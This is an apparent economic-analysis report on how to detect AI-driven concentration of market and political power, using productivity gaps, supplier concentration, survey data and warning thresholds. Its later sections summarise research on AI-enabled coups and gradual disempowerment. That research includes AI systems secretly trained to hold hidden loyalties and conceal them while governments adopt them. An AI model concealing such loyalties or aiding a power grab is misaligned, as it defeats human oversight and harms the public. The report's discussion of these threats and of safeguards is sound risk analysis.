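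Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending in October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, and kept 67% of it as operating profit. Its gross margin was 74.8%, so its prices were about four times the direct cost of what it sold. That ratio is only a rough guide to the markup, because the cost of making one more chip may differ from the average cost. Nvidia expected its gross margin to fall to 71–72% in the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

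The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its data do not cover every owner.

The market for renting computing power has become slightly less concentrated. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) shows that between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, Amazon's share of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure fell from 29% to 26%, Microsoft's fell from 20% to 19%, and Google's rose from 13% to 16%. The sum of the squares of these shares fell from 1,410 to 1,293. The three companies' combined share had risen from 61% in 2023 to 63% in 2025, according to TechInsights' *Cloud Market Share Trends*. The OECD puts it at 74% for 2023, presumably because it defines the market differently.

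Cloud market shares understate how much computing power the biggest companies control, because they measure only what companies sell. Meta, for example, is one of the five largest owners of AI chips but not a leading cloud provider. Analysts interested in leverage should therefore track ownership as well as sales.

### Competition among model developers

Developers of AI models face much stiffer competition. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Eight developers have reached the frontier, which the OECD defines as the best performance a customer can buy at each price. Three years ago, the number was two. Developers tend to stay on the frontier for only a few months.

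The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half each year. Open models helped lower prices by giving customers an alternative to the large American laboratories.

Even a leading developer can find it hard to make a profit. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Price cuts and discounts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million since the previous quarter. The loss includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for a scheme that matches employees' donations, so it understates how well the underlying business did. But Sacra, which researches private companies, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $9.9 billion, or 58% of its revenue. Much of what customers pay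 for AI models therefore goes to the suppliers of computing power, and a laundry that rents AI may depend most on a chip company it has never dealt with.

Falling model prices offer little reassurance, because customers can still end up spending more on AI. If the price per token falls by 80% but an AI agent uses 10 times as many tokens on a task as a chatbot would, the task costs twice as much. Anthropic's revenue was about 12 times higher than a year earlier, despite the price cuts. Customers' spending on AI is therefore a better measure of their dependence than the price per token.

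The OECD also points out that many AI developers own cloud services or popular software. They can bundle AI with products customers already use, which makes it harder for customers to switch. Competition faded in search engines and social media, and the OECD thinks the same could happen in AI.

Open models may not restrain prices forever, either. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that both rivals have warned American policymakers about the dangers of powerful open models. Their safety concerns may be sincere, but the companies would also gain if governments restricted these models.

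Moggi expects concentration to last rather than fade as the market matures, because developers improve AI mainly by spending more on computing power and data, and each improvement builds on earlier investments. The evidence on chips and on who owns computing power fits this view, but the constant turnover among the best models has so far counted against it.

Profit margins suggest that the largest technology companies are gaining, though not necessarily as suppliers. MITSMR Middle East's *AI Productivity Gains Have Yet to Spread Beyond the Technology Sector* cites figures from the economist Torsten Slok showing that big technology companies' margins rose from about 15% in early 2023 to about 25% in early 2026, while margins at the other companies in the S&P 500 stayed near 10%. Slok attributes the difference to AI raising technology companies' profits while most other firms have yet to earn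 much from it. The cost of large layoffs at several of these technology companies in early 2023 may also exaggerate the rise.

Suppliers are clearly earning large profits from AI, but mostly from chips. There is less evidence that a shared AI system is narrowing the gaps between its users. Adoption and usage figures mostly show larger firms ahead, so the narrowing predicted in the common-supplier case is still only a prediction.

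### Firms that cross industry boundaries

The productivity gap within an industry doesn't measure power that comes from being large in many industries. Suppose ten industries each have sales of £10 billion, and the leader in each has a 20% share. Each industry's productivity gap and HHI are the same whether the leaders are ten companies with sales of £2 billion each or one company with sales of £20 billion.

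AI suppliers are already hard to classify. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists only one industry code, 7372, for packaged software. Yet Haranas reported that Anthropic had become one of the ten largest cloud infrastructure providers. SpaceX, a rocket company, ranked sixth after buying the AI developer xAI. Nvidia designs chips but other companies make them, so official US manufacturing statistics exclude the most profitable company in the AI supply chain.

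Merging firms or moving them across boundaries can change the measured gap even if no factory or office works any differently. The table applies these changes to the five firms from the start of this section.

| | Ratio of best to worst | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 3,250 |
| The two weakest close and the leader takes their sales | 3.3 | 4,850 |
| The leader buys the two weakest | 1.4 | 4,850 |
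| Statisticians move the leader to another industry | 4.0 | 3,000 |

The acquisition has the largest effect on the ratio. The leader now has 65% of the market, but its average output per hour falls from £100 to £43 because its accounts include the two inefficient businesses it bought. It looks barely better than its remaining rivals. Data on individual plants would avoid this problem, since the plants are unchanged and their ratio is still 10, but would not show that the same company now owns the best and the worst.

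Reclassification is more misleading, because the HHI falls along with the productivity gap. Comparing the two measures would reveal the closures and the acquisition but not the reclassification. To find it, an analyst would have to look for large firms whose industry codes change from one year to the next.

Firms also buy companies in other industries. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, secwatch.observer reported. Hugging Face runs a site where developers share open models, so the deal could give the dominant chip supplier influence over one of the main ways customers find alternatives to closed models. The deal would not show up in any industry's productivity gap. The OECD's paper on downstream markets also mentions the risk that large firms will buy emerging competitors. If they buy a promising start-up before it has many sales, neither the gap nor the HHI will change much.

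### Models that laboratories keep to themselves

The OECD's evidence that the lead keeps changing hands comes from models that customers can buy. The leading laboratories also have stronger models that nobody outside can use. So eight developers might be competing at the frontier of commercial models while one or two of them have much better models internally.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to make them safe enough to release. Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. One idea was to sell products for fields such as science and office work while keeping the most capable AI in-house.

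In August, Anthropic publicly described a smaller advantage. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company used an unreleased system called Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. The blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the company describing Model 2 as "somewhat more capable" than Mythos 5, then its strongest named model. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Mills's sources may have been describing newer models, since the industry changes a lot in three months.

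None of this would appear in productivity statistics until a laboratory used it commercially. Suppose two laboratories each have 2,000 staff and sales of £2 billion, or £1 million per worker. One moves a tenth of its computing power from paying customers to an internal model that speeds up its research, and its sales fall to £1.8 billion. Its profits would fall too, and it would look 10% less productive than its rival, although it may be about to overtake its rival.

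The laboratories depend on others, which limits what they can do with such a lead. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that other companies still use most of the world's AI computing power, but that Anthropic and OpenAI could rapidly increase their share over the next few years.

Selective release is easier to detect than full secrecy. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of its hacking abilities, and OpenAI was preparing a similar model for a small set of companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). If some banks got such a model and their competitors did not, the productivity gap among banks should eventually widen, which is the signal the indicator depends on.

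An AI lab could also use an unreleased model to compete with its customers. If it opened a legal service that needed a tenth of the usual staff, the productivity gap among law firms would jump, but only after the lab had built its lead. Even then, the jump would not appear in the official US series, which excludes law.

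## Combining the gap with faster data into a usable warning

The official American data on productivity gaps leave out law and most other office work, and they are old. In early December 2026, the newest figures covered 2021 for manufacturing and 2017 for retail. The Census Bureau appears to have added nothing since it released the retail data in 2025.

The next release will be hard to compare with the old ones. The manufacturing gaps came mainly from an annual factory survey, which the Census Bureau ended after 2021 and replaced with a broader one that starts with 2023, according to its *Annual Survey of Manufactures (ASM) FAQs*. The Bureau's five-yearly census of manufacturers could supply the gaps for 2022, but later years will have to come from the new survey. The change therefore comes almost exactly when any effect of generative AI would begin. Merely drawing a new sample for the old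 survey may have moved the gap sharply in 2019, and a whole new survey could easily have a larger effect. An analyst can allow for this by comparing manufacturing industries that are exposed to AI with those that are not, provided the change affected both groups about equally.

The new survey is also slow. The Bureau released its results for 2024, from about 350,000 companies, on 24 November 2026, Newsroom America reported. Calculating productivity gaps from individual companies' answers will take even longer.

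Productivity has also grown slowly in American manufacturing. Output per hour there rose by 0.3% a year between the end of 2019 and the third quarter of 2026, compared with 2.3% for all businesses outside farming, according to *Productivity and Costs* (2026), from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Figures for services come out sooner, and BLS's *Productivity and Costs by Industry* already covers 2025 for some of them. But these are industry averages, which can stay steady while the leading firm's productivity rises sharply and a weaker firm's falls.

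### How long each source takes

The table compares delays, counted from the end of the period that the figures describe.

| Source | Delay | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly national productivity | 7–10 weeks | Whether the whole economy has sped up | Differences between firms |
| Official US productivity gaps | About 3 years for manufacturing, 8 for retail | Gaps among factories and shops of all sizes | Most services, and everything since 2021 |
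| National business registers (UK, France, Denmark) | Usually 1–2 years, plus time to get access | Gaps, entry and closures in most industries, including services | Most firms' prices, and multinationals' business abroad |
| Orbis | About 2 years for good coverage | Comparisons between countries, and who owns whom | Many small firms, and most unlisted American ones |
| Listed companies' accounts | 1–3 months | Leaders' sales and profits | Most laggards, and separate figures for each industry |
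| Census Bureau's survey of AI use | Under 3 weeks | Share of businesses using AI, by sector and size | How much they use it, and what they gain |
| AI vendors' usage data | Days for the vendor, but outsiders wait until it publishes | How heavily each customer uses AI | Rival vendors' customers, and what users produce |

National registers are the best substitute for the official American data on productivity gaps because they cover services. France's figures come largely from tax returns, and Danish researchers can link each firm to its employees. The UK's main business survey covers all large firms and a sample of small ones. But in 2026, researchers can use a register to confirm only what happened in 2024 or 2025.

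Listed companies' accounts are the fastest way to calculate an actual gap. LNS Research does this for more than 600 industrial companies. It found that the strongest had pulled further ahead of the rest every year since 2019, according to BriefGlance's *Manufacturing's Great Divide*. That widening started three years before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about AI. LNS also sells advice to manufacturers, who are more likely to buy it if they fear falling behind.

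AI vendors have a similar interest. OpenAI, which gains if other firms decide they must buy more, reported that its heaviest business users were pulling away from the median firm. Usage data can also be vague about what people use AI for. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that measures based on chat logs tend to put too many chats into generic activities common to many occupations. An analyst would struggle to tell from such data whether a law firm was using AI for legal work or for email.

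Ramp, which sells company payment cards, publishes an index of the share of businesses that pay for AI. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), the index put that share at more than half in September 2026, when the Census Bureau's figure for AI use was about 24%. Ramp's index covers its own customers and leaves out free tools and AI features built into other software. In *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, Ramp argued that the Bureau's old question had missed many users. Ramp had an interest in saying so, but the Bureau's own interviews confirmed it. Some businesses had thought the question did not apply to them because they did not see themselves as producers. Others had answered no at first, but on further discussion said they used AI for work not directly tied to production.

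### What can go wrong with the fastest official figures

Every two weeks the Census Bureau asks roughly 200,000 American businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. It draws a new sample of 1.2 million businesses each year and contacts each one every 12 weeks, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026). Businesses do not have to answer, and the Bureau does not edit their answers. About 117,000 businesses, or roughly 10%, responded to one supplement, according to a presentation published by the National Academies.

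The Bureau adjusts for businesses that don't respond, but it puts all those with 20 or more employees in one size group. If companies with 20,000 employees respond less often than companies with 50, the adjustment will not correct for the difference. The Bureau also leaves businesses that operate in several sectors out of its sector figures, though it counts them in the national total. The survey is therefore weakest for very large firms, which matter most for a warning about power.

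Changes to the question have caused bigger problems. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) traces the effect of the broader wording introduced in November 2025 on the figures for companies with at least 250 employees. About 12% of them reported using AI in September 2025, about 30% in February 2026 and 41% in October 2026. Only the last two figures are comparable. Under the old question, the rate had seemed to be falling in the summer of 2025, and the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the decline.

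In October 2026 the Bureau changed the wording again, because an executive order required it to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The national rate hardly moved, from 24.6% to 24.2% and then 25.0%, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In health care and social assistance the rate fell from 27.6% to 24.6%. But that sector's rate had dropped by three points in February, with no change in wording, and recovered two weeks later, so a fall of that size may be noise. Willison averages six consecutive rounds, which covers the whole sample once and removes much of the noise.

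The survey also counts a ten-person landscaping company the same as a large bank. *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown 2026) compares three figures from late 2025. The Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used AI, and a survey of workers found that 41% used generative AI in their jobs. An Atlanta Fed survey that weights firms by number of employees put adoption at 78%. None of these figures shows how much firms use AI. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

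### A working procedure

An analyst could combine these sources in six steps.

1. Pick exposed industries before looking at their gaps, and write the list down. An analyst who picks industries because their gaps have widened will always find something alarming. Scores of how much of each industry's work AI could do are a good starting point, and data on actual use are a check. In Ramp's data, industry matters much more than company size, with information first and finance and insurance close behind. The list should include some less exposed industries for comparison.

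2. Track the gap at the top and the gap at the bottom separately. Listed companies' accounts give an early reading of the top, and national registers can confirm it a year or two later. An industry with 30 listed companies has only one or two in its top 5%, so there it is better to compare the top quarter with the median. American companies usually report staff numbers only once a year, so a quarterly figure for sales per employee is partly a guess.

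3. Check whether the same firms stay on top. In the OECD's research, about 55% of the most productive service firms had also been in the top group a year earlier. If every leader has the same chance r of staying another year, the average stay is 1/(1 − r) years, which is 2.2 years when r is 55%. If r rose to 80%, the average stay would be 5 years, and at 90% it would be 10.

4. Check the leaders' prices, profits and labour shares. American listed companies rarely disclose their total wage bill, whereas British companies above a certain size have to. The national labour share is no substitute, because it includes every industry and was falling long before generative AI.

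5. Count new firms, closures and acquisitions. BLS's *Business Employment Dynamics Summary*, which covers jobs at businesses that open and close, had reached the first quarter of 2026. The analyst then has to compare closures with merger announcements, because a firm that a rival has bought can look like one that failed. Small takeovers often go unannounced.

6. Check the AI suppliers. The most useful figure is the share of an industry's value added that goes on AI, and whether suppliers' profit margins are rising with it. Ramp's data show Anthropic overtaking OpenAI in 2026 as the provider that most businesses pay, so the lead among suppliers was still changing hands. But the index counts paying customers rather than payments, so it would miss a price rise.

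No official statistic yet covers the last step well. According to the agenda for the OECD's *Competition in the AI landscape* (2026), an event about new indicators, traditional indicators do not readily capture AI's effects on markets, and defining the markets is particularly complex.

A Census Bureau survey also offers a quick check on whether large firms are using AI to produce the same output with fewer people. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 95.7% said it had not changed, 2.3% said it had risen and 2.0% said it had fallen. The answers were similar for small and large firms, so AI-driven staff cuts were probably not widening the gap much at that point.

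### Reading the signs together

The same gap can mean different things, depending on the other signs.

| Reading | Most likely explanation | Evidence of concentration | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide gap, high turnover among leaders | Firms are experimenting with a new technology, or the data are noisy | Weak | Whether many new firms are entering, and whether the gap remains when averaged over three years |
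| Wide gap, fixed leaders, rising margins | Leaders are keeping their gains and rivals cannot copy them | Strong | Whether the leaders' market share is rising and their prices are falling |
| Narrow gap, heavy exit | The weakest firms have closed or sold up | Possibly strong | Who took over their customers |
| Narrow gap, rising supplier profit | Firms rent similar AI, and the supplier takes much of the gain | Strong for the supplier, weak for its customers | How easily customers could switch, and what rival suppliers charge |

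An analyst who investigates only the industries where the gap has widened will miss the two readings with a narrow gap, and so won't check closures and suppliers in the industries that most need those checks. The checks should cover every industry on the list.

A wide gap can be temporary even when the same firms stay in the lead and their margins rise, because an efficient firm earns unusually high profits until it has expanded or its rivals have caught up. Waiting for three annual readings in a row would rule out many such cases. But the third reading comes at least two years after the first, and in American data the gap has tended to widen only about three years before productivity growth picks up.

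### How often a warning would be wrong

Suppose an analyst follows 1,000 industries, and 100 of them are heading for lasting concentration. The gap widens in 70% of those 100, and in 40% of the other 900 because of recessions, bursts of start-ups, new survey samples and other ordinary causes. These numbers are invented because nobody has measured the real ones.

The gap widens in 430 industries, but only 70 of them, or 16%, are heading for concentration. A widening gap therefore raises the probability of concentration from 10% to 16%, enough to justify a closer look but not much more.

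Suppose the analyst also looks for a second sign, such as leaders raising their prices, that appears in 60% of the industries heading for concentration and 20% of the others. If this sign is independent of the gap, it should appear in 42 of the 70 correct warnings and 72 of the 360 false ones. If the analyst warns only when both signs appear, 42 of 114 warnings are right, or 37%.

| | Heading for concentration | Not heading for concentration | Share that are real |
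|---|---|---|---|
| All industries | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Gap has widened | 70 | 360 | 16% |
| Independent second sign also appears | 42 | 72 | 37% |
| Second sign appears, but shares the gap's data | 42 | 162 | 21% |

A third independent sign of the same strength would raise the figure to 64%. Choosing industries well helps just as much. If a quarter of the listed industries were heading for concentration instead of a tenth, 37% of warnings based on a widened gap alone would be correct.

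The last row of the table covers the case where the two signs come from the same data. Profit shifting, for example, can raise a subsidiary's sales per worker and its profit margin together, even though nothing in the business has changed. The second sign still appears in 180 of the 900 harmless industries (20%), but because errors like this one make the two signs appear together, the gap has also widened in 162 of those 180. When both signs appear, the warning is then correct only 21% of the time, barely better than with the gap alone.

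An analyst who calculates the gap, the markup and the labour share from the same set of accounts has little more than one piece of evidence. Price lists, bankruptcy records and AI suppliers' accounts are better second signs because they come from different records. But even separate sources can reflect the same cause. A recession, for example, can both widen gaps in total factor productivity and close weak firms.

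### Choosing the threshold

The false alarm rate depends partly on how much the gap must widen before the analyst counts it. Suppose that ordinary fluctuations alone give three-year changes in the log gap an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.08, and that industries heading for concentration widen by an extra 0.10 on average. These numbers are also invented. With 1,000 industries, 100 of them heading for concentration, and normally distributed changes, the results are:

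| Flag the industry if the gap widens by more than | Real cases caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 77 | 278 | 22% |
| 0.08 | 60 | 143 | 30% |
| 0.16 | 23 | 20 | 53% |

About half of the strictest rule's flags are correct, but it misses 77 of the 100 real cases. The low threshold makes sense if a flag only leads someone to check which firms are ahead, and the high one if a flag leads to expensive action. All three results are optimistic because they account for random fluctuations but not recessions or deregulation.

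A single threshold for every industry works poorly for changes in the gap, as it does for the gap's size. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 1987–2021, the three-year change in the interquartile gap in total factor productivity had a standard deviation of about 0.18 in beverages and 0.05 in truck trailers and vehicle bodies. A rule that flagged any widening of more than 0.10 would have flagged beverages in 8 of 32 years and trailers in none. It is better to compare each industry with its own past, for example by flagging a widening of more than 1.5 times its usual standard deviation. The analyst should set the rule before seeing the new data, since it is easy to find a threshold that flags whatever already looks worrying.

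### Revisions and changes in what firms report

The warning is supposed to come while national statistics still look ordinary, but those statistics can be wrong when they first appear. The UK's Office for National Statistics had relied on a survey that increasingly overestimated hours worked. *Introducing our improved measure of productivity* (Taylor, 2026) explains that when the office changed its method, its estimate of productivity growth between 2009 and 2019 rose from 0.7% to 1.3% a year. More recent figures had the same problem. *UK national productivity trends* (Barbas, Valero and Van Reenen, 2026) found that output per worker grew by 0.3% between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026 according to the survey, but by 2.8% according to administrative records.

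An analyst using the survey could have seen flat British productivity and concluded that a widening gap was an early signal, when productivity was already rising. American revisions are usually smaller. *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* put growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026 at 2.1%, and a later BLS release raised this to 2.4%.

To test whether the gap gives early warning, researchers should use the figures available at the time as well as the revised ones. The St. Louis Fed keeps past versions of economic data for this purpose in an archive called ALFRED. Analysts should also save each set of figures they use with its date, so that others can later check whether the warning came before the concentration of power.

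Firms can also change their productivity figures without changing how well they work. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, sales of £200 million and £100 million of bought-in goods and services. It replaces 200 support staff with a contractor that charges £7 million. Its sales per employee rise by 25%, from £200,000 to £250,000. Its value added per employee rises by 16%, from £100,000 to £116,250, so value added only partly corrects for the outsourcing. If the company describes the change to investors as a gain from AI, it will look like the kind of leader the warning is meant to find. An analyst can check whether payments to outside suppliers rose as employment fell.

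Firms would have more reason to distort or withhold data if regulators started to act on the gap. A dominant firm could move staff between subsidiaries to look less productive, stop answering voluntary surveys or publish less about its AI use. Vendors could stop releasing usage data that made their customers look dominant. Payroll and tax records are harder to manipulate because a firm that misreports them risks penalties. They arrive too late to give the first warning, but an analyst can use them to check whether a lead in published accounts also appears in the firm's tax filings.

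## What a warning would imply for political and strategic risk

If the same firms stay ahead, their profit margins rise, and independent records show their rivals going out of business, an analyst would have good evidence that economic power is concentrating in that industry, but not that it will become lasting power over public decisions. That shift could happen if the leading firms gain influence over the rules, if governments come to depend on a few suppliers, if employers and governments need fewer workers, or if one group alone has the strongest AI systems.

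### Lobbying and elections

The economist Luigi Zingales argued in 2017 that a firm with market power can afford to seek political influence and has a stronger motive to do so, according to *Artificial Intelligence*. The firm can then use its political power to protect its market.

A firm's motive to lobby grows with its market share. Suppose a new licensing rule would be worth £10 million a year to the laundry industry, and lobbying for it would cost £3 million. A laundry with a fifth of the market would gain £2 million, so it would not pay for the lobbying alone, but a laundry with half the market would gain £5 million, so it would. A productivity lead strengthens this motive only if the firm has already turned it into market share.

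AI companies have been lobbying more. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying the US federal government in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the news division of the government watchdog POGO. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). These sums are tiny for such companies, and Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue is more than 15,000 times what the three companies spent. A lack of money therefore does little to limit their lobbying, and higher productivity would hardly change how much they can afford.

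They and their investors spend far more on elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted over $180 million in donations from AI developers, executives and investors ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. The money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections, and to groups that do not disclose their donors. The organisation, which campaigns for tighter rules on political money, argues that corporations tend to get the policies they pay for.

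The November results did not support a simple version of that claim. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that voters' anger about data centres helped the Democrats win control of Congress.

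Election results are an incomplete test of influence, however. White (2026) points out in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the super PACs won every race that was already safe for their candidates. Those winners may still feel grateful, and other lawmakers may avoid a fight with a rich opponent even if its candidates often lose. The companies also want different things, and POGO notes that some favour more oversight. An analyst should therefore look for rule changes that helped a leading firm and hurt its rivals, and check who lobbied for them.

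Political power can also come before market power. *Political influence and corporate profits* (2026), a study of Hungarian firms, reports that the government gave regulatory privileges to favoured groups, and links those privileges to more concentrated markets, higher prices and higher profits in farming, construction and finance. Banking became more concentrated, yet its efficiency reportedly fell during the 2010s. The study presents its evidence as suggestive. If the study is right, firms gained market power without first becoming more productive, so a productivity gap would have given no warning.

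### Governments that depend on a few suppliers

In 1945 the economist Albert Hirschman argued that a large state can turn its smaller trading partners' dependence into political power. A company that supplies AI might gain similar power over a government that cannot run its tax office or army without that AI.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes how this could happen:

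1. Governments want economic growth and fear falling behind other countries, so they give AI companies lighter rules than other firms.
2. This advantage helps the companies buy up other businesses, and they absorb much of industries such as energy and logistics.
3. Governments come to see the companies as essential to national security and form partnerships with them.
4. The companies can then hurt a country or a disfavoured firm by cutting off its access to critical systems.

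Carvalho presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. It also depends on how hard it is for rivals to catch up with the leading AI companies. Chip suppliers currently face much less competition than model developers.

No published work appears to have measured how much governments depend on particular AI suppliers. Counting contracts would not be enough, because a tax office might buy AI from three companies but keep its records in a form that only one of their systems can read. A better measure would be how many suppliers could take over each essential service and how long the switch would take.

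Dependence might also lead a government to take control of its supplier. Carvalho notes that factories came under state control during major wars, and that Henry Ford's car plants switched to building bombers in the Second World War. Such a takeover would concentrate power in the government rather than in the company.

The connection with the productivity gap is very weak. The official gaps compare private businesses within an industry, so they leave out government agencies. They also usually don't compare the supplier with its other customers, because those customers tend to be in different industries.

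### Workers with less leverage

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without a coup or AI rebellion. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. By the paper's figures, about 60% of American GDP has gone to workers for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given them reasons to build schools and extend the vote.

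If AI could do people's work better and more cheaply, firms and governments that kept relying on people would lose ground to those that switched to AI. Citizens might still vote, and might even become richer, while having less and less influence over decisions. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the worst case, which they call absolute disempowerment, people could no longer afford basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

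They also argue that a remedy in one part of society can weaken another part. For example, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income protects living standards, but it makes citizens dependent on a government that no longer relies on their taxes.

In this account, much of the power could pass to the AI systems that make the decisions, and not necessarily to a small group of people. That shift might not show up at all in productivity gaps between firms. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation, among other things.

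The closest existing comparison is with rentier states, which get much of their revenue from a natural resource such as oil. All corporate taxes together provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If the share from taxes on AI companies approached those oil shares, that would be a much more direct warning than any productivity gap. AI could also weaken citizens more than oil does, because it would not run out and could replace soldiers and officials as well as taxpayers.

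Oil revenue does not determine how a government treats its people, though. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 a year, and each had been under the same ruler since the 1970s. Oman expanded its public services, and deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when the rate in Equatorial Guinea was still 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to whether rulers feared revolt. Norway had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can protect people, but only if they are in place before the money arrives. Oman's example is less reassuring, because AI might help rulers prevent the revolts they fear.

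*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. But widespread job losses might provoke a political reaction that slows AI down, as opposition to data centres has begun to do in American elections.

A productivity gap is an unreliable sign of how much leverage workers have. Suppose five laundries employ 500 workers, and the best laundry is twice as productive as the worst. If only the best one replaces workers with AI, its output per worker rises and the gap widens. If all five replace nine in ten of their workers and wash the same amount of linen, output per worker rises tenfold at each. The best is still twice as productive as the worst, although 450 people have lost their jobs. So far, the great majority of American businesses have reported no effect of AI on their total employment.

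### Sole access to the strongest systems

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that someone who wants to seize a country has always needed many other people to help. Soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can refuse to carry out orders. AI systems that can do these jobs would remove that obstacle. The authors identify three ways in which this could let a small group take power:

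- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally instead of to the law.
- Someone could secretly train AI systems to serve their own interests, and the systems could keep this loyalty hidden while governments and armies adopted them.
- A few people could have sole access to AI that is extremely good at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Nobody has carried out such a coup, so the evidence concerns only some of the conditions for one. Laboratories already have models that outsiders cannot use, and they depend heavily on other companies for computing power and customers.

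A group could use AI to stage a coup without any earlier economic signal, since it could be a government or a laboratory that never sold its best system. Safeguards against coups therefore should not wait for the productivity gap to widen. Davidson and his co-authors recommend, for example, that developers build AI systems to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check those systems for hidden loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several groups that can restrain one another.

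### How quickly people and organisations can change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that AI will transform society and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of the transformation will depend more on people and organisations than on what the models can do. Even if AI discovers drugs much faster, for example, clinical trials still take years. They criticise AI executives who expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles, and note that some of the industry's strongest critics make the same assumption.

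*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, made a longer case. It counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so "normal" does not mean that the effects will be small.

If organisations are slow to adapt to AI, it would concentrate economic power over years, and analysts would have more time to notice. The evidence from firms mostly fits this view, since adoption has been uneven and the measured gains small. But slow organisational change could also widen the productivity gap, because some firms reorganise much faster than others.

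The argument is weaker when one group has sole access to the strongest systems. Thousands of companies have to change how they work before AI reshapes an industry, but a single laboratory or security service could use a powerful model without waiting for anyone else. The disagreement with Davidson and his co-authors is partly about how many people have to cooperate before AI gives someone power. It is also about who has access, because Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

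### Dominant firms that lost their position

Another reason for calm is that dominant firms have often declined. The US Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911, and AT&T gave up its regional phone companies in 1984. IBM led the computer industry for decades but lost control of the personal computer market to its suppliers and rivals.

Whole classes can lose power too. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Millidge's argument that owning capital is not enough to stay powerful when technology changes quickly. England's landed aristocracy started the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. By the same reasoning, today's AI leaders could lose to newcomers, and a different AI model already takes the lead every few months.

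These cases are only partly reassuring. AT&T's dominance of American telephones lasted for most of the twentieth century. The aristocracy lost power to another wealthy group, and much of the population gained political influence only later.

Carvalho gives several reasons AI might be harder to restrain than earlier technologies. Factory machines took over physical work, and many people moved into jobs that depended on thinking. If AI takes over thinking too, there may be few better jobs left to move to. Almost every industry can also use the same AI system, and a company can sell it worldwide without building local factories. Because AI has military uses, governments may want to protect the leading companies instead of breaking them up.

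The military argument seems to matter most for whether regulators would act, because it affects their motives. Their independence also matters, because a competition authority might one day rely on a dominant company's AI to investigate that company, whereas the courts did not need Standard Oil's help to reach a verdict. Nobody knows yet whether these differences will outweigh the ordinary forces that have brought down dominant firms. A government can cheaply reduce the risk of such dependence by giving its regulators access to AI from several suppliers.

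### Matching the response to the evidence

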